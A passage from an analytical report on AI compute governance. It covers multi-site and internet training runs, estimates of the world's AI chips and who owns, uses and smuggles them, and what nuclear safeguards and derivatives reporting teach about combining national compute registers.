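Companies have two ordinary reasons to spread their runs further, one of which is electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts if current growth continues, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* quotes the head of the largest American utility as saying that some sites could readily support one gigawatt, but that five would take some work. Several smaller data centres on different parts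 of the grid could share the load.

The other reason is that chips break down. Google's researchers simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. Conventional training did useful work only 58% of the time, even when it could continue with fewer chips, whereas training split across eight loosely connected groups did so 88% of the time. The same method let Google mix older and newer chips and add spare capacity at distant sites partway through a run. A developer that trained like this couldn't say in advance exactly how much of the work each site would do, so a register that required the location before the run would need a correction afterwards.

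In *multicluster training*, Lockwood takes Nvidia's work on adding cross-site support to its standard communication software as a strong sign that multi-site training is becoming mainstream. Nothing in the software confines training to one country. Whether companies train across borders will depend more on where they can get power, chips and permission to build.

### How fast the gap is closing

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 and that of leading runs about fivefold, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. Epoch AI calculated that it would close in about five and a half years if both trends held. It thought this unlikely to happen before 2030.

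Recent growth has been slower than the long trend. Between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, the size of the largest internet run grew about eightfold, or roughly fivefold a year, which is no faster than the leading models grew. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a far bigger model on the network that had produced Covenant-72B, after the original team left. The model the network produced in August, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, had only ten billion parameters.

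Its training also differed from the earlier run's. Separate participants took the best model so far, trained it further and entered the result in a contest, and each winner became the starting point for the next round. There were 2,163 contests and 203 wins in 70 days. Anyone keeping a register would have to decide whether to count this as one run or thousands, and whether to include the losing entries.

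Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a conventionally trained open model. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 23 billion parameters for each token and is to be trained on 18 trillion tokens. This would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B, and the developers planned to finish the main training in under three months.

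Legal thresholds stay where they are while both kinds of run grow, so internet runs could reach them long before catching up with the leading companies. Covenant-72B was about 21 times below 10^25 FLOP and 210 times below 10^26. Starting from its completion in March 2026, the two growth rates give these dates:

| Growth of internet runs | Reaches 10^25 | Reaches 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold a year | Spring 2027 | End of 2027 |
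| Fivefold a year | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

The slower row looks more plausible, provided somebody will pay for the run. The figures from Lidin and colleagues imply that each Covenant participant averaged about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would need nearly 290 such participants at once, whereas Covenant-72B averaged 17. Cruz puts the cost of one participant's chips at about $50 an hour, so the run would cost roughly $35 million. This estimate doesn't allow for any loss of quality from using more sites.

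Past volunteer projects suggest that a run of this size is possible. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI also compares AI training with the Bitcoin network, whose equipment cost about $30 billion. The same money would buy a data centre capable of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin pays participants directly for their computing, and it is much less clear how an open AI model would earn comparable sums. A researcher whom Cruz debated in 2025 compared decentralised pre-training to "fighting gravity".

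Epoch AI thinks that bandwidth won't be the main obstacle and that the leading companies will avoid internet training because they can afford more efficient data centres. It still thinks internet training matters for regulators, because rules that rely on monitoring large data centres can't cover models small enough to train without one, and the size of those models is rising.

No one has published a run that trained a model above a legal threshold in several countries at once. Internet runs cross borders but are still too small, and the company runs that are large enough have no documented foreign sites. Company runs are more likely to cause trouble for national ledgers soon, because Google has probably already passed 10^25 FLOP with a multi-site run and would only need to add a data centre abroad. Google would still know the total and could report it. An internet run above the threshold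 would come later, if at all, and a regulator might have to ask hundreds of participants where their chips were.

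## Where the world's AI chips are, who owns them and who rents them

A regulator who has to ask owners where their chips are can at least compare the answers with an independent estimate of how many chips exist. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, which compiles them from company accounts, analysts' reports, customs records and satellite images. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In May, Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave the latest total, about 20 million.

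Even the later figure probably describes the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which covers sales up to then, puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total.

Five makers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's chart of sales by company, *Ranked*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months. At that rate, the makers would have shipped another 22 million by the end of September 2026, bringing the total to about 42 million. This is only an extrapolation, but it fits well with shipments of Google's own chips, called TPUs, which rose from 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 to about 2 million three quarters later.

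### Working back from company accounts

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter but only occasionally says how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales therefore splits the revenue among the types of chip, using remarks in the company's earnings statements, and divides each part by an estimated price:

chips sold = revenue from that type ÷ average price per chip.

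Estimates of chip numbers based on revenue depend heavily on the assumed price per chip. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and the later H200). That would be about 5 million chips at $25,000 each, but 4.2 million at $30,000. Large buyers rarely publish what they pay, and some of the revenue comes from complete servers, so revenue per chip overstates the price of the chip itself.

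Nvidia's chief executive announced how many chips the company had sold outside China up to October 2025, providing a rare check on estimates of its sales. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper.

| Generation | Nvidia's figure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | 15% too low |
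| Both, in chips | 7 million | 6.84 million | 2% too low |
| Both, in H100-equivalents | 11.5 million | 10.65 million | 7% too low |

(The last row counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s.)

The model estimates the total number of chips more accurately than the number in either generation, because the errors offset each other. The errors offset less in computing power, since a Blackwell chip is much faster than a Hopper. The remaining gap of 850,000 H100-equivalents equals 29 clusters of the size used in earlier examples. Nvidia's figures are round numbers, so some of the gap may come from rounding.

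The chief executive spoke of 6 million Blackwell processors, counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. A register that didn't define "chip" could therefore be off by a factor of two even if every count in it were accurate.

Other makers disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that does the physical design and places the orders with the factory. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's accounts, and the price per chip from production costs and profit margins. For Amazon, it relies mainly on the company's statement about sales of one chip, and for Huawei, on outside analysts.

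Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence ranges, most of which extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon. The ranges for Huawei are not based on a revenue model, and Epoch AI warns readers not to take them too literally. This makes China's total harder to check, because Huawei has become the country's largest source of AI computing power.

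The sales figures count delivered chips, whether or not they are running. Nvidia and other sellers record revenue when their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, receives the hardware. At 4.5 million H100-equivalents a quarter, a two-month delay before installation would leave 3 million delivered but not yet running. Epoch AI also leaves out smaller makers and doesn't subtract retired chips. It expects retirements to have little effect because recent sales make up most of the stock. That is reasonable while sales grow this fast, but would be less so if they slowed.

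Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against their capital spending. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. Keeping that share for 2025 would have implied that Nvidia chips had become a smaller part of Meta's investment just as Meta was spending much more on AI, so Epoch AI raised it to about 13%. The adjustment seems sensible, but it is a judgement about what is plausible, and Meta hasn't confirmed it.

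### Looking at the data centres

Financial accounts show who paid for chips but seldom where the chips went. Epoch AI therefore also uses satellite images and building permits to track the largest data centres, recording their location, computing power, electricity use and construction progress. This data is largely independent of the sales figures.

They also cover much less. Epoch AI says in *AI Chip Owners* that its data-centre map accounts for only a minority of the world's AI compute. A separate count by an investment firm, published in Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), traced about 461,000 Hopper-generation chips to known clusters, fewer than one in eight of the 4 million that Nvidia had sold outside China.

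Observers often have to infer the number of chips from the electricity supply, and the conversion changes as chips improve. OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity for three successive years, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts as follows:

| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | about 520,000 |
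| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | about 640,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | about 920,000 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the conversion assumes OpenAI's new chips each year resembled Nvidia's overall sales for that year. An inspector who applied the 2023 ratio to the 2025 power figure would get fewer than a million H100-equivalents and miss over 40% of the computing power. Electricity use is therefore good evidence that a large site exists, but estimating the site's compute requires knowing which chips it contains.

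Lists of data centres also mix finished sites with plans. One chart published by Voronoi gives a total of 79 million H100-equivalents for 496 clusters in ten countries. That is about four times the latest estimate of all AI compute sold, probably because the chart includes clusters that haven't been built yet. A Federal Reserve (2026) note that uses Epoch AI's cluster data shows planned expansion up to 2030 in a separate chart.

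### What an H100-equivalent measures

Converting chips into H100-equivalents requires choosing a number format. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, because developers now widely use 8-bit numbers to train and run models. Twenty million H100-equivalents have a peak speed of about 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, twice the 16-bit figure.

The number of H100-equivalents is usually the same whether chips are compared in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, because most AI chips speed up by the same factor as the H100 when they switch to 8-bit. Google's older TPU v4, one of the exceptions, is no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit, so it counts as about 0.14 of an H100 in the 8-bit comparison and 0.28 in the 16-bit one.

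The choice of number format matters more for new chips, many of which can also work with 4-bit numbers. A Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, but it would count as about five if each chip were credited with its fastest format, because the H100 has no faster 4-bit mode. That would raise the total for the 3 million Blackwells sold outside China by October 2025 from 7.5 million H100-equivalents to 15 million.

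A register that listed only numbers of chips would make China's stock of Nvidia H20s look several times more powerful than it is. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export controls, and each one has only 0.15 of an H100's peak speed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by April 2025 China had imported H20s with a combined power of about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 1.5 million chips.

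Physical chips and H100-equivalents are easy to confuse because their world totals happen to be almost the same. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million physical chips by late 2025. Many were slower than an H100 and many were faster, so the average was close to one H100 per chip. Nvidia made about half of the chips but supplied more than 66% of the computing power.

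Peak speed is also only a rough guide to usefulness. Training usually depends on how fast a chip can calculate, and Epoch AI considers the conversion to H100-equivalents most accurate for training. Running a finished model depends more on how quickly the chip can move data in and out of memory. In one year, Epoch AI's separate index of the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while ordinary 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. A register based on H100-equivalents would therefore have understated how much more the chips could do for users.

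Official statistics don't use a common unit. The Federal Reserve note measures clusters in 16-bit operations per second and treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because the available records are incomplete. The Chinese plan mentioned earlier set a target of more than 300 × 10^18 FLOP/s by 2025, without giving the number format or a separate figure for AI chips. If the target covered only AI chips, it would equal about 300,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 150,000 at 8-bit. Both figures are far below Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, even though the target also includes ordinary servers. Without the missing details, an outsider can't use the target to check that estimate.

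### Different shares for the same chips

Epoch AI now publishes separate estimates of where AI compute is, who owns it and who uses it. The largest entries are:

| Basis | Place or company | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | United States | 72% | Since 2022 |
| Location | China | About 10% | Since 2022 |
| Ownership | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% | End of 2025 |
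| Ownership | Google alone | About 25% | End of 2025 |
| Ownership | Chinese companies | Just over 5% | End of 2025 |
| Use | OpenAI | 1.74 million H100-equivalents (range 1.25–2.19 million) | End of 2025 |
| Use | Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | End of 2025 |
| Use | Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | End of 2025 |
| Use | Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | End of 2025 |
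| Use | SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | End of 2025 |

The American figures of 72% and 71% are close by coincidence and do not confirm each other. The location estimate comes from customs and production records and includes every owner in the United States. The ownership estimate covers only five companies, which often build data centres abroad. Their share has grown from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

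China's two figures differ partly because the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's central estimate of these is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Including them would raise China's share to about 8% of the 20 million, closer to the location estimate of 10%. However, the estimates cover different periods and use different methods, so the closer match is only weak support for either figure.

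OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips, so they would hardly appear in a register of owners, although they were among the three largest users. The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 31% of the total. The rest went to other cloud customers, recommendation systems, advertising and many smaller uses that Epoch AI doesn't track separately.

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are especially wide because their parent companies divide chips between AI research and other products without publishing the split. Whoever runs a register would have to ask the parent companies for internal records. Anthropic's bills from its cloud providers would contain much of the same information.

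### What an error of 10% can hide

Suppose every government keeps a chip register and an inspector compares the combined total with Epoch AI's estimate. If the estimate is 15 million H100-equivalents and could be wrong by 10%, the margin of error is 1.5 million, equal to about 52 of the 29,000-H100 clusters used in earlier examples. The same percentage gives a margin of 2 million, or about 69 clusters, for the newer total of 20 million, and 4.2 million, or about 145 clusters, for the extrapolated total of 42 million.

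The inspector's task gets harder as the industry grows, because a 10% error covers more computing power each year while a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs the same amount as before. To detect one missing cluster in a total of 20 million, the inspector would need an estimate accurate to about 0.15%.

An error of 10% is also optimistic. If the total had the same range as most of Epoch AI's individual estimates, it could be from 13 million to 30 million. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because errors for different makers partly cancel and Nvidia's disclosures limit the error in the largest item. But even the estimate for Nvidia, which has the best figures, was off by 7% when checked against those disclosures.

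A difference of 2 million H100-equivalents between world totals would exceed all the compute that OpenAI, the biggest known AI developer, was using at the end of 2025. Comparing those totals could therefore miss an undeclared holding as large as OpenAI's entire supply.

A small difference in cutoff dates can hide a cluster. Chipmakers shipped about 49,000 H100-equivalents a day in the last quarter of 2025, so if the register's count ended one day later than the sales estimate, the two totals would differ by more than the size of the cluster the inspector was looking for.

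World totals are still good enough to show that American companies own far more AI compute than Chinese ones, or that the stock has grown several times over since 2023. They could also reveal that a government had declared only half of a very large stock. Finding a smaller omission requires comparing records for one company, one shipment or one site.

### Purchases that don't match the site

Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is one example of such a narrow comparison. According to the figures Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, describes Megaspeed as reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of purchases.

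The difference of 50,000 chips is 37% of the chips in Megaspeed's own records. It equals about 111,000 H100-equivalents, which is only 0.6% of the world total and far too little to notice there.

National ledgers could count these chips differently. Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia, so a Malaysian ledger based on import papers might still list chips that one based on inspections would leave out. A Singaporean ownership ledger could show all 136,000 if it relied on purchase records. A Chinese location ledger would include none, some or all of the missing chips, depending on where they went. The gap doesn't prove that any reached China, and Epoch AI's model of smuggling allows for none having done so.

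In their indictment of people affiliated with Super Micro, American prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI reports that the alleged scheme as a whole involved servers worth $2.5 billion, and estimates their computing power at about 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the allegations are true, an export record would place the chips that reached China in the declared buyer's country.

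A chip diverted to China doesn't necessarily make the world total wrong. If the declared buyer's country keeps listing the chip and China doesn't, the combined registers still include it once, but both countries' shares are wrong, and an inspector who visits the declared site won't find the chip there. The total omits the chip if neither country lists it and includes it twice if both do.

Trade statistics suggest that the last kind of error could be large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with smuggling worth more than $3 billion. If the whole difference were modern AI servers at about $45,000 per chip, it would represent some 70,000 chips. These chips would be counted twice, once in a Malaysian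 stock calculated as imports minus recorded exports and again in a Chinese stock based on recorded imports.

The true number could be much lower, since countries often value or classify the same shipment differently, and not all servers contain AI chips. Customs categories are generally a poor substitute for a chip register. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses a category of processors whose worldwide imports were worth $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing in roughly the same year was $39 billion, so the category must be mostly other products.

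A jump in trade can help inspectors decide where to look. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. Some buyers may simply have wanted their machines before a planned American licensing rule took effect. The figures don't identify the chips, their final owners or their next destination.

### How much smuggling the estimates can detect

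Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the true amount at 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling becomes public. Epoch AI assumes the fraction is probably between 10% and 80%, with a middle value of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The number of diverted chips would be ten times the number in the public record if the fraction were 10%, and 1.25 times if it were 80%.

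Epoch AI also estimated the amount from reports of how many sellers there were in China and how much each one sold. The central estimate was 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. The two estimates are reassuringly close, but they aren't completely independent, because some of the same chips may appear in both the seller reports and the diversion cases.

Earlier estimates are even less independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, started from that estimate to reach a cumulative figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's model of the sellers also relied heavily on it. Three similar results are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent estimates would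 be.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that China could have obtained and also estimates the compute needed to train and serve China's models. The second estimate doesn't rely on customs papers or sales reports, so it could reveal a large error in the chip count. But Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, so their models may need more compute than there is in China.

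### Chinese developers in Malaysian data centres

Fortune (2025) reported in June that Malaysia was looking into press accounts of a Chinese company training AI models on Nvidia servers in Malaysian data centres. According to Tom's Hardware, the company first rented the servers through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. The Malaysian data-centre company later asked its client to register in Malaysia instead.

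A location ledger would put these chips in Malaysia throughout. A use ledger based on the name in the contract would assign them first to Singapore and then to Malaysia, even though the same Chinese developer used them both times. China would appear only if the ledger recorded the customer's ultimate parent company.

According to Epoch AI, this kind of renting was generally legal under American export controls as of April 2026, unless the customer or the work fell under sanctions or restrictions on particular uses. It needn't involve smuggling, and Epoch AI leaves it out of both its smuggling estimate and its figures for Chinese ownership. A government that used either figure to measure what Chinese developers can train would miss the compute they rent abroad.

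American companies' sites abroad create the opposite problem, because the host country and the United States may both list the chips.

Even when a data centre, its owner and its user are all in one country, a register can need to list both companies separately. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user. The American total is the same whether chips are counted by location, owner or user, but a regulator looking for the developer would go to the wrong company if the register recorded only the owner.

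### Export files, customer checks and location tools

Export licences are the most obvious existing source for a cross-border register, because an application names a buyer and a destination. But their coverage changes with the law. The United States introduced broad controls on advanced AI chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Nvidia then sold the weaker H20 in China until April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for that chip too. The department eased the restriction in July, and China responded by limiting imports. By April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to export the more powerful H200 to China.

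A register built only from licences would have missed most of the nearly 1.5 million H20s, because Nvidia sold those chips before they needed a licence. Epoch AI could still estimate their number from Nvidia's revenue. Such a register could also overcount, because a company may receive a licence and never ship the chips.

The draft American rule for worldwide permits would have filled many of these gaps, but the Commerce Department withdrew it in March 2026. Existing controls don't create an approval record for every foreign sale. Where licence files exist, they show where a chip was meant to go when it left the seller. The government holding these files may not want to share them, which affects whether an exporting country could run a global register. Even with full access, other governments would still need later records of resale and use.

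Importing countries could supply some of those records. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Malaysia's trade minister announced a task force and plans for tighter regulation. Records of arrivals and departures would help resolve the mismatch with China's trade figures, but would not identify a foreign developer who rented the chips after they arrived.

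American regulators have no general list of remote users, because the 2023 executive order that called for reports on foreign customers is no longer in force. Those reports would not have covered a Malaysian-owned cloud company in any case. Sanctions checks may require a provider to know something about its customers, but they don't produce a record of how much compute each customer used.

Tools that locate chips, such as the one Nvidia released in November 2026, are designed to show where chips are, not who is using them. A reliable location check could help an inspector find out whether Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips were where its records placed them. For the Chinese developer in Malaysia, the same tool would correctly show that the chips were in Malaysia, but the regulator would still have to ask the data-centre company who was using them.

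## How other fields add up national reports

Customs files, export licences and company accounts serve different purposes, so they are hard to combine into a count of chips. In four other fields, governments set out to combine their records, and they have had between 17 and about 65 years to find out what goes wrong.

| What the reports cover | Who holds the raw data | Who adds it up | How errors come to light | How long it took |
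|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear material | Plant operators, who report to a national authority | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Stocktaking, inspections, matching shipments to receipts | First rules in 1961, stronger powers to look for undeclared material in 1997 |
| Derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) | Databases called trade repositories | Each supervisor, for the data it can see | Comparing both parties' reports of a trade | Agreed in 2009, common product codes in American and European reports from 2024 |
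| International bank claims | Banks, which report to their central banks | Bank for International Settlements (BIS) | Checks by central banks and the BIS | One set from the 1970s, the other from the 1980s |
| Greenhouse gases | National agencies | UN climate secretariat | Reviews by foreign experts | Treaty in 1992, last main rules on trading reductions in 2024 |

### Weighing plutonium

The nuclear accounts divide each country into "material balance areas", most of which are single plants. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) sets out the method. An operator takes the result of the last stocktaking, adds everything that has arrived since and subtracts everything that has left. This gives the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. The operator then measures what is there, and the difference is "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The US Department of Energy's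 *Material Unaccounted for* writes it as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE,

where PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the stock at the end. The production balance for chips described earlier has the same form.

Japan's Office for Atomic Energy Policy publishes the whole calculation in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Japan's reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, began 2025 with 3,784 kg of plutonium. Transfers to and from waste and radioactive decay reduced this by a net 0.6 kg. Stocktaking then found 3.2 kg less than the recorded amount, leaving 3,781 kg after rounding. The country's fuel fabrication plant had 0.5 kg more than its recorded amount.

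A loss of 3.2 kg is less than a tenth of one per cent of the stock. It is also well below the "significant quantity" of 8 kg of plutonium, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA treats MUF as an estimate of how much could have gone missing without anyone noticing, not as evidence of theft, because instruments are imperfect and plutonium powder sticks to equipment. The Japanese plants recovered no plutonium in 2025, which made the sum easy. If a plant handled eight tonnes a year with an error of 0.1%, its total would be uncertain by 8 kg.

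The older Japanese plant at Tokai had a much larger discrepancy. In January 2003, government scientists said that the plant should have extracted 206 kg more plutonium than the 6.9 tonnes it had produced since 1977. In April, The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the government had cut the figure to 59 kg, still more than seven significant quantities, and blamed a computational error. The IAEA had inspected the plant since 1977 but did not agree with Japan on random sampling of the liquid waste until 1996, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The agency concluded that past measurements had been wrong and that nobody had diverted any material. A reporting system can therefore contain a large error for two decades, even under inspection.

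Chips are easier to account for in this respect because they can be counted individually. The Department of Energy distinguishes plants that handle powders and liquids from those that hold separate items, such as sealed fuel rods. Where operators only have to count items, MUF should be zero, and any other figure means something is wrong. A data centre's chip account should also balance exactly.

### Matching one country's exports to another's imports

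The IAEA also compares the sender's report of each shipment with the receiver's. According to *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), the agency received about 900,000 transaction reports a year, about 500,000 of them for transfers. Its software could automatically match about 95% of transfers within a country, but only 25% of those between countries. Staff had to deal with the rest by hand, and some stayed unresolved for years or decades.

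Most of the causes were mundane. A sender might give the code of a plant that had closed, or a ship might break down and return with its cargo after the sender had reported the export. Countries with nuclear weapons report some transfers voluntarily, so a sender may report a shipment that the receiver leaves out.

These results suggest that national chip registers may have trouble exchanging lists. Even with a standard format, a central agency and several decades of practice, the nuclear system still needed a person to review three-quarters of its cross-border transfers. Chips have permanent serial numbers, which should raise the success rate, but only if both countries copy the numbers correctly.

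One rule from nuclear accounting would be easy to borrow for AI chips. The receiver first enters the sender's figure, even if its own scales give a different one, and then reports the difference as a separate correction. The two records match from the start, and the difference remains visible. An importing country could likewise enter the exporter's list of serial numbers, then separately report any chips that never arrived.

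A country's reports to an international agency can differ from its domestic records. In 2025, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sent the IAEA over a thousand reports containing about 500,000 lines of data. ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* says that these differ from the records at British sites because domestic law and the agreement with the IAEA have different reporting requirements. ONR was still helping the agency to understand the differences. Sign conventions also differ. Losses are positive in the IAEA's formula but negative in Japan's report and in ONR's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2019/20*, which lists −2.058 kg of plutonium at Sellafield, for example. Adding figures without converting them to the same convention would cancel one country's losses against another's.

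### Japanese plutonium in Britain and France

Japan has had much of its used fuel reprocessed abroad, so the same plutonium could be counted in two national accounts. Nine countries began talks in 1994 on a common way to publish their civilian plutonium stocks. Under the guidelines that followed, each country's main figures cover plutonium on its own soil. Separate figures show how much of that is foreign-owned and how much the country holds abroad.

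At the end of 2024, Japan had 8.6 tonnes at home and 35.8 tonnes abroad, 21.7 of them in Britain and 14.1 in France. The main lines for the three countries, in tonnes, give

140.9 (Britain) + 113.7 (France) + 8.6 (Japan) = 263.2.

If Japan had entered everything it owned, the sum would have been 299.0 tonnes, with 35.8 counted twice. The extra lines also make it possible to check one country's report against another's. According to ONR's *2024 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium United Kingdom*, foreign bodies owned 24.1 tonnes of the British stock. The 21.7 tonnes Japan reported in Britain fit within that figure, leaving 2.4 tonnes for other owners. If Japan had reported 30 tonnes there, one of the two accounts would have been wrong.

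This is a working version of the repair suggested earlier for overlapping chip ledgers. It needs no secret data and very little central machinery.

Adding up national reports gives a complete total only if every country reports. Japan's Office for Atomic Energy Policy collected plutonium figures for the end of 2024 from the IAEA's publications. They add up to about 379 tonnes, but the entry for China, one of the nine countries in the original talks, is "unreported". These accounts also exclude plutonium in weapons.

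The IAEA's inventory has similar gaps. It starts from a country's initial report, which inspectors verify and later reports update. In 2023, the agency applied safeguards in 189 states, and for 74 of them it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 107, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared. In the five states that the nuclear treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons, it covered only selected facilities, so coverage is thinnest in the countries with the largest nuclear programmes. A chip register that likewise let the leading powers choose which data centres to include would miss most AI compute, since the United States and China host over 80% of it.

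A good national total can also quickly become unreliable. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's stock of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kg, an estimate based on Iran's declarations, earlier inspections and its plants' past operating records. The stock included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites that month, and the inspectors left. A year later the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was.

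### Derivatives trades without shared numbers

The financial crisis of 2008 showed how little supervisors knew about privately negotiated derivatives, including who owed what to whom. In 2009, the leaders of the G20 agreed that firms should report all such contracts to trade repositories. Countries set up the repositories separately. Patterson (2014), in *FSB Publishes OTC Feasibility Study, Number of Trade Repositories Rises to 25*, counted 25 repositories running or about to open in 11 jurisdictions.

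Supervisors now had a great deal of data that they could not easily combine. Suppose a bank in London and a bank in New York agree a contract worth $100 million. If each reports it to a local repository, the two databases total $200 million. Halving the total would be right only if every contract appeared twice, but some appear only once. The BIS can halve the total for contracts between dealers in its own market survey because it knows that both dealers have reported. Repository data needs an identifying number for each trade so that analysts can match the two reports.

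A total for the whole market doesn't reveal a firm with dangerously large bets either. A firm might report a moderate bet to each of three repositories, and only someone who could link the three reports would see how much it stood to lose. The training run split among three countries poses the same problem.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20, compared three options in its *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014): (1) put all the data in one central database, (2) leave the data in the repositories and use a central system to find and combine it on request, or (3) have each authority collect the raw data from the repositories and combine it itself. Lovegrove (2014) reported on a law firm's blog that, in the final study, the FSB judged both central options much better than leaving the work to each authority.

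The FSB wanted work on a global mechanism to go ahead without waiting for common identifiers. But it also said that governments needed to look harder at the costs, at who would run the system and at the laws restricting access to the data before launching a project, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2014). Some firms thought even the study premature. The OTC Space's *Feedback to The FSB on Their Data Aggregation Consultation* quotes a trade body, the FOA, which wanted the FSB to define the purpose of global aggregation before working out how to do it. The objection was fair, because a total for the whole market, a warning about one firm and a search for market abuse each require different data. Similarly, adding up the world's compute requires different data from searching for one training run that has been split up.

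The identifiers came first. Firms have a 20-character code called the legal entity identifier, which can link to a record of the firm's parent company. Each type of contract has a product code, and each trade has its own number. American regulators began requiring the product code for most derivatives in January 2024, and new European reporting rules that use it took effect that April. The central system the FSB preferred did not follow in the decade after its study.

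Agreeing on the three sets of numbers took fifteen years, but compute registers could use the existing code for firms as it stands. They would still need a code for each type of chip and a number for each training run, and it would be much easier to agree on these before twenty countries had built incompatible databases. The legal obstacles may be harder to remove, because an official can use a common number to match two records only if the official is allowed to see both.

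### One loan in two sets of statistics

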